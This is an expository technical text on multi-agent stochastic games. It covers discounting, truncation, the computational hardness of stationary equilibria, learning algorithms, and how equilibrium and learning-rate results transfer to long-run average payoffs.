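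One example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that keeps taking the direct route is eventually destroyed, which ends all deliveries. The direct route's long-run average per step is therefore 0, compared with 4 for the safe route. This holds both in expectation and on a single run, so the two measures don't really conflict. Even the direct route's expected total falls behind after about 1,900 steps. The mistake in preferring it is to score each trip as if it always began with a working robot, as training in separate episodes would do.

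In their coin-toss example, an agent stakes all its wealth in every round, and the wealth grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% with equal chance. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, but typical wealth shrinks by about 5%. Starting from 100, wealth after 100 rounds has an expected value of about 13,000 and a median of about 0.5. Such growth can't occur in a finite stochastic game, where payoffs are bounded and depend only on the current state and actions.

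Baumann and colleagues also point out that other learners can make an agent's environment non-ergodic, because their policies keep changing. Suppose two learners in the investment game discount with $\gamma=0.8$ and start with identical policies. Which of them ends up investing alone may then depend on chance. Once they have settled, the investor averages 0.357 per step and the other player 0.571. Before learning starts, each player's expected average is 0.464, which neither will get on any run. The learning process is therefore non-ergodic, even though the game is ergodic for every fixed profile.

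## Carrying a theorem from one model to another

A theorem about one kind of stochastic game applies to another if a translation between the games preserves each player's value for every policy profile. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses this criterion to separate exact reductions from structural analogies, in which two models share a form but not their solutions. One such analogy is that each learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which is true only if the other players keep their policies fixed rather than learning too. The paper also notes that a reduction may help with computing an equilibrium of a known game but not with learning one, because it may require transition probabilities that learners don't have.

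### Five checks

1. Match the scores, including their scale: the discounted total $V_i$ or the normalised payoff $(1-\gamma)V_i$.
2. Match the policies, both those that the equilibrium may use and those available to a deviating player. An equilibrium among policies that depend on the step number need not give a stationary one.
3. Check whether the learners can reset play. REINFORCE needs complete episodes with fixed policies, so its convergence theorems don't cover updates after every step of a single run.
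4. Check that play reaches the states the theorem needs, under all the policies it covers.
5. Recompute the constants and the clock. With stopping probability $\zeta$, $E$ episodes take about $E/\zeta$ steps.

The last conversion is accurate for long experiments because the number of steps in $E$ episodes has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-\zeta)/E}$, which is at most 1% for 10,000 episodes. D'Andrea and Light's policy-gradient bound fell to 0.1 after 64 million episodes at $\gamma=0.8$, which corresponds to 320 million steps.

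As an example, take a zero-sum game with the investment game's transitions and $\gamma=0.8$. Zhang's theorem on single runs covers it only after the repair described earlier, in which play restarts with probability 0.1 after each step, in either state with equal chance, and the players discount by $\gamma'=8/9$. The values $V'$ in the restarted game satisfy

$$V'(s) = V(s) + \frac{0.1\,\gamma'}{1-\gamma'}\,V(\rho) = V(s) + 0.8\,V(\rho).$$

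A best response maximises $V(s)$ from every state at once, so it also maximises $V'(s)$. The duality gap of the restarted game from $s$ is therefore the original gap from $s$ plus 0.8 times the original gap from $\rho$. Neither term is negative, so Zhang's bound on the restarted game also bounds the original gap from $s$.

The constants do change. For the players, $1/(1-\gamma')$ is now 9 instead of 5, and the longest average travel time is $L=20$, so the factor $(1-\gamma')^{-9/4}(L+1)^{1/4}$ in the bound is about 300. Using $\gamma=0.8$ in the same formula would give 80 and understate the number of steps needed by a factor of about 200.

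### Cutting a discounted game short

A discounted game can be cut after a fixed number of steps with little effect on its payoffs. The steps after the first $H$ have total weight

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=H}^{\infty}\gamma^t = \gamma^H \le e^{-(1-\gamma)H}$$

in the normalised payoff. With payoffs between 0 and 1, cutting after $H=\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps therefore costs at most $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this formula gives 461 steps, and solving $0.99^H\le0.01$ directly gives 459. To keep the error in the unnormalised total below 0.01, the players need 922 steps by the same formula.

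Equilibria of the shortened game also carry over to the full game, with a similar added error. Suppose a profile is a $\delta$-equilibrium of the shortened game in normalised payoffs. In the full game, a deviating player gains at most $\delta$ during the first $H$ steps and at most $\gamma^H$ afterwards, whatever fixed policies the players use after step $H$. The profile is therefore a $(\delta+\gamma^H)$-equilibrium of the full game.

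The shortened game keeps the discounting, so a payoff at step $t$ still has weight $\gamma^t$. This game differs from one in which all $H$ steps count equally, so a theorem for equal weights applies to it only if the theorem allows payoffs to depend on the step number.

### The policy now needs a clock

In the shortened game, the players' best actions can depend on how many steps remain. The investment game at $\gamma=0.8$ gives an extreme example. Let $D_k$ be a player's advantage from being in state 1 rather than state 0 with $k$ steps left. With $k+1$ steps left, investing in state 0 costs 0.5 and adds $0.8D_k/3$, so it is worthwhile when $D_k>1.875$. This condition does not depend on what the other player does at that step. Working backwards from the end,

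$$D_{k+1} = 1 + 0.6D_k \ \text{ if nobody invests}, \qquad D_{k+1} = 1.5 + \tfrac{D_k}{15} \ \text{ if both invest}.$$

| Steps left, including this one | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of state 1 at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 1.63 | 1.98 |
| Who invests in state 0 now | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Both | Nobody | Both |

The pattern continues, with both players investing at every second step. If both will invest at the next step, being in state 0 then is less of a disadvantage, so neither has enough reason to invest now. The pattern, repeated forever, is also an exact equilibrium of the game without a cut. Each player expects about 1.54 from state 0 at an investing step, compared with 1.25 in the stationary equilibrium where both invest half the time.

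None of the game's three stationary equilibria resembles this policy, and the policy is no longer an equilibrium if it ignores the time step. The truncation formula gives 24 steps for $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the players use their first-step policy at every step, both always invest in state 0, and either could gain 0.21 per episode by not investing. If the game is instead truncated after 25 steps, the same shortcut makes them never invest, and either could gain 0.5 by investing. In normalised payoffs these gains are 0.043 and 0.1, well above the intended error of 0.01.

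At $\gamma=0.99$ the problem almost disappears in this game. Both players invest in state 0 at every step except the last two, so the policy for the early steps is also a stationary equilibrium. Whether players can ignore the time step therefore depends on the game, and they should check the stationary policy for profitable deviations before using it.

### Why stationary equilibria are harder to find

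Backward induction finds coarse correlated equilibria easily when policies may depend on the step number. At the last step, every state is a one-shot game, and a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of it. The resulting values supply the future part of the payoffs in the one-shot games at the previous step, and the process repeats back to the first step. In a two-state game cut off after 461 steps, this takes 922 linear programs.

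Under a stationary policy, the value of the next state depends on what the players do there, which may depend on the value of the current state, so the values can't be computed backward from a last step. This circularity makes the problem PPAD-hard.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem is set in a huge directed graph where each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. A short program computes each node's neighbours. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One must exist because the graph is finite and the path cannot run back into itself. But if nodes have 100-bit names, the path may have about $2^{100}$ steps, and nobody knows a method that always finds an end without following the path.

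A problem belongs to PPAD if an efficient translation turns it into this path problem. It is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD itself. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem would also give an efficient way to find such an equilibrium.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved two kinds of hardness for stationary coarse correlated equilibria in two-player games. Both hold at $\gamma=1/2$, where random-stopping episodes last two steps on average:

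- If the equilibrium must hold from every state, finding one is PPAD-hard for some constant error $\varepsilon>0$.
- If it need only hold on average over the starting states, the problem is PPAD-hard for an error of $c/S$, where $S$ is the number of states and $c$ a constant. Hardness for a constant error follows from a conjecture called PCP for PPAD.

The $c/S$ result follows from the result for every state. Players take turns in these games, so a correlated policy is equivalent to independent ones and no player's best possible gain from any state is negative. If that gain, averaged over $S$ equally likely starting states, is at most $\varepsilon/S$, then it is at most $\varepsilon$ from each state.

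At $\gamma=1/2$, the steps after the seventh carry less than 1% of the total weight, so seven rounds of backward induction give a good approximate equilibrium in which strategies depend on the step number. Finding a stationary equilibrium is still hard at this $\gamma$, so the hardness does not come from having to look far ahead.

### How a game can encode a circuit

The hardness proofs turn a circuit into a game. Each variable becomes the probability of an action in some state, and payoffs and transitions force the variables to obey the circuit's gates. The circuit may contain loops, so finding values that satisfy every gate at once can be hard.

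*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) constructs games in which one player, the controller, determines all the transitions. In each state that represents a variable, the other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 when the other player chooses action 1. With $\gamma=1/16$, the controller's normalised payoff from such a state is at most $19/64$ if the other player chooses 1 there with probability at most $1/4$, and at least $45/64$ if that probability is at least $3/4$.

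In a NOT gate from variable $u$ to variable $v$, the controller's action 0 in the state for $v$ leads to the state for $u$, and action 1 leads to an absorbing state worth $1/2$. If $u$ is low, the absorbing state is better, so the controller chooses 1 and the other player copies that choice. If $u$ is high, both choose 0. A loop of three NOT gates has no consistent assignment of zeros and ones, so all three variables must take intermediate values in a stationary equilibrium. With a clock, the players can instead switch between 0 and 1 from one step to the next, much as they do in the shortened investment game.

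The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture states that finding values that satisfy all but a small constant share of a circuit's gates is still PPAD-hard. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that versions of the conjecture for different kinds of circuit are equivalent. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced a proof of a stronger version. With that proof, the hardness for a constant average error no longer depends on a conjecture.

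### How far the hardness extends

Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved that finding approximate stationary Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete in turn-based games for every $\gamma \in [1/2, 1)$. Their games have many players, but each controls only one state and receives nonzero payoffs in at most four states. The problem becomes easy if each player receives nonzero payoffs only in one state that the player controls, and all these payoffs have the same sign. Such games have deterministic equilibria, which the players can find by repeatedly switching to better policies.

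For turn-based games, Jin and colleagues also show that a Nash equilibrium with a clock can be found in polynomial time when $1/(1-\gamma)$ is polynomially bounded, because only one player chooses at each stage of backward induction. If two players move at once, even a single stage can be a PPAD-hard one-shot game. Allowing a clock therefore makes coarse correlated equilibria easy to compute in general, but not Nash equilibria.

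The 2025 paper *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* gives a concrete number for the hard accuracy in two-player turn-based games. With payoffs between 0 and 1, finding a stationary $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every

$$\varepsilon < \frac{3-2\sqrt2}{288} \approx 0.0006$$

in normalised payoff. This leaves open whether a fast method exists for an error of 0.01. The paper also proves that even exact stationary equilibria of these games belong to PPAD, so a game specified by fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. With three players, some games have only irrational equilibria. With four, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, a problem for which no polynomial-time method is known.

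These earlier proofs relied on players taking turns, which removes any benefit from correlation, so the hardness might have been only that of computing Nash equilibria. The July 2026 result of Farina and colleagues rules this out, because both players affect payoffs in every variable state and their actions can be strongly correlated. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium remains PPAD-complete with two players, two actions each and a single controller. The problem is hard at constant error when the equilibrium condition must hold from every state and, assuming PCP for PPAD, also when it must hold only on average. Without that assumption, the average version is hard for errors below a constant divided by $S^2$.

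The problem becomes easy if the controller does not affect payoffs in such a game, because the others can solve a one-shot game in each state and the controller then faces a single-player problem. It also becomes easy if the players may draw a shared random seed once, before play, and use it to choose a stationary profile for the whole run. Only the controller's policy affects how often play visits each state, so standard no-regret methods can find a suitable lottery over profiles. As with other such lotteries, averaging it into one stationary policy may not give an equilibrium.

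| What a coarse correlated equilibrium may depend on | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|
| The current state | PPAD-hard, even with one controller |
| The current state and a seed drawn once | Polynomial if one player controls the transitions |
| The current state and the step number | Polynomial, by backward induction |
| The full history | Polynomial, for example with V-Learning |

Hardness at one discount factor carries over to every larger one. Suppose a game has discount factor $\beta$. Farina and colleagues add a chance of staying put, so that play follows the original transitions with probability $\tau$ and otherwise remains in the same state. With discount factor $\gamma$ in the new game, the normalised values satisfy

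$$v = (1-\gamma)r_\pi + \gamma\big[(1-\tau)v + \tau P_\pi v\big].$$

Choosing $\tau = \beta(1-\gamma)/(\gamma(1-\beta))$ turns this into $v=(1-\beta)r_\pi+\beta P_\pi v$, the equation of the original game, so every stationary profile keeps the same normalised payoff. Going from $\beta=1/2$ to $\gamma=0.99$, for example, requires $\tau=1/99$, which means play makes a real transition on one step in 99 on average.

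Daskalakis and colleagues instead raise the discount factor by adding moves to a dead state, the construction used earlier for stopping probabilities that depend on play. This preserves unnormalised totals, but raising the factor from $1/2$ to 0.99 makes the normalised errors 50 times smaller, so a hardness result for an error of 0.01 would become one for an error of 0.0002.

The hardness result that averages over starting states also holds for long-run average payoffs. If play restarts from $\rho$ with probability $1/2$ after every step, each stationary profile's long-run average payoff equals its normalised discounted payoff at $\gamma=1/2$. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard for average payoffs, even with such frequent restarts, although ergodicity guarantees that stationary equilibria exist.

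### Learning a policy with a clock

Backward induction requires a known game. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm, SPoCMAR, that learns a nonstationary coarse correlated equilibrium from episodes of $H$ steps. Learning is hard because learners must gather enough data about a state at step 50 before they can learn what to do at step 49, but they may not yet know how to reach that state.

SPoCMAR keeps a list of pairs of states and steps that it knows how to reach, along with a policy for reaching each one. It works in stages:

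1. Starting with the last step and moving backwards, the players replay the stored policies up to the current step, as well as a policy of random actions. At that step, each player chooses an action with a no-regret learning rule for the state they are in.
2. The average payoffs give estimates of what each state is worth at that step. Pairs that are not on the list get the highest possible value, which encourages the players to reach them.
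3. The players test the resulting policy. If it often reaches new pairs, they add those pairs to the list and begin another stage. Otherwise, they keep the policy and stop.

Each stage except the last adds at least one pair, so there are at most order $SH$ stages. The final policy draws joint actions from those recorded during learning, so the players need shared randomness to follow it.

For discounted games, the number of episodes needed for a normalised error of $\varepsilon$ is, up to logarithms,

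$$\frac{S^3\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\varepsilon^3},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions available to any player. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, but contribute only a factor of 2. The dependence on the discount factor is much worse. For two states, two actions each, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives $1.6\times10^{27}$ episodes. Each episode has 461 steps, so this is about $7\times10^{29}$ steps. At $\gamma=1/2$ it gives $1.6\times10^{10}$ episodes of about ten steps.

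This guarantee holds on average over the starting states. No algorithm could guarantee an equilibrium from every state, since the learners may never see some states.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) follows the same route from fixed-length to discounted games for players who learn independently. In its fixed-length setting with full feedback, the error after $T$ episodes is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-(H+1/3)}$ episodes. Substituting $H=\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ gives roughly

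$$T \approx \exp\left(\frac{(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

which grows faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$ but much more slowly than an exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. At $\gamma=1/2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, with $H$ rounded up to 10, the fixed-length rate already gives about $10^{21}$ episodes before constants.

The learned equilibrium is sparse, meaning it is a lottery over a limited number of profiles in which the players act independently. For any fixed discount factor, if the defining problem of PPAD takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such an equilibrium to inverse-polynomial accuracy. This lower bound does not apply to SPoCMAR because its policies correlate the players' actions afresh at every step.

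### From discounted payoffs to long-run averages

The long-run average has no weights that shrink over time, so cutting the game short doesn't help. The bias function provides the comparison instead. For a fixed stationary profile $\pi$ in an ergodic game, let $g$ be a player's long-run average payoff and $h$ their bias function. The average-payoff Bellman equation is

$$r_\pi = g + h - P_\pi h.$$

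Substituting this into the discounted sum and collecting the terms in $h$ gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_\pi^t r_\pi = g + (1-\gamma)\Big[h - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_\pi^{t+1}h\Big].$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one. In each state, the bracket is therefore the value of $h$ there minus a weighted average of values of $h$, which cannot exceed the span of $h$ in size. So from every starting state $s$,

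$$\big|(1-\gamma)V(\pi;s) - g(\pi)\big| \le (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{span}(h_\pi).$$

In the investment game, the span is 1.64 if both players invest. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 0.0164, and the true difference from state 0 is 0.0119.

To carry over an equilibrium, the bound must also cover the profiles that result from deviations. Suppose the span is at most $B$ for every stationary profile and every player. If $\pi$ is a $\delta$-equilibrium in normalised discounted payoffs, then for any stationary deviation $\pi'$,

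$$g(\pi') \le (1-\gamma)V(\pi') + (1-\gamma)B \le (1-\gamma)V(\pi) + \delta + (1-\gamma)B \le g(\pi) + \delta + 2(1-\gamma)B.$$

The profile is therefore a $(\delta+2(1-\gamma)B)$-equilibrium for the long-run average. The bound also covers deviations that use memory, because the opponents' policies are stationary. Choosing $\delta=\varepsilon/2$ and $1-\gamma=\varepsilon/(4B)$ makes the profile an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

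In the investment game, $B=4$. The span is largest when nobody invests, because a start in state 1 then yields one unit per step for four steps on average. An exact discounted equilibrium is therefore a 0.1-equilibrium for the long-run average if $1-\gamma\le0.0125$, which means episodes that average at least 80 steps. This bound is cautious. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is 0.8, but in the equilibrium where only one player invests, neither player could gain more than 0.02 in long-run average payoff by deviating. The loss is serious at $\gamma=0.6$, where nobody invests and either player could gain 0.357.

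Jin and colleagues prove a similar result using the mixing time $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, the number of steps after which the state distribution is within a fixed distance of its long-run form under every stationary profile. If $1-\gamma=\varepsilon/(9t_{\mathrm{mix}})$, a discounted equilibrium with normalised error $\varepsilon/3$ has error at most $\varepsilon$ for the average. Their result also allows several groups of recurring states. In the investment game $t_{\mathrm{mix}}=5$, so an error of 0.1 requires episodes of 450 steps, compared with 120 under the bias argument with the same normalised error.

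Roch and Wang extend the approach to games in which players plan for the worst transition probabilities in a set. When $1-\gamma=\varepsilon/D$, where the constant $D$ depends on the game, every discounted $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is also an equilibrium for the average payoff, up to an error of order $\varepsilon$. Their proof also requires the normalised discounted payoffs to converge to the average payoffs at the same rate for all stationary profiles.

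The Big Match has no such uniform speed. Suppose player 1 commits with probability $x$ at each step and player 2 always goes right. Player 1 earns 1 per step while waiting, for $(1-x)/x$ steps on average, and then 0 forever. The long-run average is 0, so the bias is $(1-x)/x$ at the start and 0 after commitment. At player 1's optimal discounted policy, $x=\zeta/(1+\zeta)$, this span is exactly $1/\zeta$, and the error bound is

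$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{span}(h) = \zeta\cdot\frac1\zeta = 1.$$

Making the player more patient doesn't shrink it. The true error doesn't shrink either, since the normalised discounted payoff is always $1/2$ and the average is always 0.

### Zhang's learning rate for average payoffs

The same argument turns Zhang's bound for discounted zero-sum games into a bound for long-run averages, with no new condition on the game. If play reaches every state from every other within $L$ steps on average and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, starting in one state rather than another can change the total payoff by at most $L$ before play reaches the better state, so the span of the bias function is at most $L$ for every stationary profile.

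The duality gap contains one best-response payoff for each player, and each changes by at most $(1-\gamma)L$. So

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathrm{avg}} \le (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Gap}_{\gamma} + 2(1-\gamma)L.$$

Setting $1-\gamma=\varepsilon/(4L)$ makes the last term $\varepsilon/2$. The rescaled discounted gap must then be at most $\varepsilon/2$ too. Multiplying Zhang's bound by $1-\gamma$ changes its factor $(1-\gamma)^{-9/4}$ to $(1-\gamma)^{-5/4}$, so the condition is

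$$C\,\frac{A+B}{(1-\gamma)^{5/4}}\left(\frac{L+1}{t}\right)^{1/4} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are now the players' numbers of actions and $C$ collects constants and logarithms. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{(2C(A+B))^4\,(L+1)}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^4} \;=\; \frac{(2C(A+B))^4\,(L+1)\,(4L)^5}{\varepsilon^9}.$$

The number of steps grows as $\varepsilon^{-9}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for a fixed discount factor. The extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ comes from moving the discount factor closer to 1 as the target error shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes 512 times as many steps, compared with 16 times as many when the discount factor is fixed. Zhang does not state this rate, which follows from combining the discounted theorem with the bias bound.

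Zhang's sharper bound, which applies when $L+1$ is below $1/(1-\gamma)$, improves the rate. Here $1/(1-\gamma)=4L/\varepsilon$, so the condition holds for any small $\varepsilon$. For fixed numbers of actions, the bound replaces one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the gap with $L+1$. This removes four of the five powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the step count, leaving order $L^6\varepsilon^{-5}$, so halving the error takes 32 times as many steps.

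With $L=10$, two actions each, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=1$, the general bound gives about $5\times10^{21}$ steps and the sharper one about $3\times10^{15}$. The number of steps in a transferred theorem can therefore depend heavily on which version of the original bound one starts from.

The players must choose $\gamma$ before they start. If they keep it fixed, the discounted gap goes to zero but the guarantee for the average never improves beyond $2(1-\gamma)L$. They could raise $\gamma$ during the run, but that would change the game they are learning, and Zhang's theorem assumes a fixed discount factor.

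Methods designed for average payoffs can avoid these extra steps. Under the same condition on travel times, Wei, Hong and Lu's algorithm needs only order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps. However, the learner must see the opponent's actions, and the guarantee covers only that learner's regret.

### What carries over

| Result | New setting | Does it carry over? | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria with a constant stopping probability $\zeta$ | Discounted game with $\gamma=1-\zeta$ | Exactly | Nothing, if players care only about expected totals |
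| Stationary equilibria on average over $\rho$, with constant $\zeta$ | Long-run average with restarts from $\rho$ | Exactly | A gain of $\varepsilon$ per episode becomes $\zeta\varepsilon$ per step |
| Hardness of stationary equilibria at $\gamma=1/2$ | Any larger $\gamma$ below 1 | Exactly | Play stays put on most steps |
| Hardness on average over $\rho$ at $\gamma=1/2$ | Long-run average with restarts | Exactly | Half of all steps lead to a restart |
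| Equilibrium of a discounted game cut after $H$ steps | The full discounted game | With an error of at most $\gamma^H$ | The policy needs a clock |
| Stationary discounted equilibrium | Long-run average | With an error of at most $2(1-\gamma)B$ | The bias span must be at most $B$ for every stationary profile |
| Zhang's $\varepsilon^{-4}$ steps at fixed $\gamma$ | Long-run average in zero-sum games | With an error that shrinks as $\gamma$ rises | $\varepsilon^{-9}$ steps, or $\varepsilon^{-5}$ with the sharper bound |
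| Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | A long random-stopping game with a cap | Only as an approximate equilibrium | The unravelling argument removes the exact equilibrium |
| Discounted optimal policies in the Big Match | Long-run average | No | The value carries over, but securing it takes memory |
| Efficient methods for equilibria with a clock | Stationary equilibria | No | The problem becomes PPAD-hard |
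| REINFORCE's convergence over episodes | One run with an update after every step | No | The gradient estimate is no longer unbiased |
| Last-iterate convergence on a single run in zero-sum games | Games with general payoffs | No | Local games no longer have a unique value |
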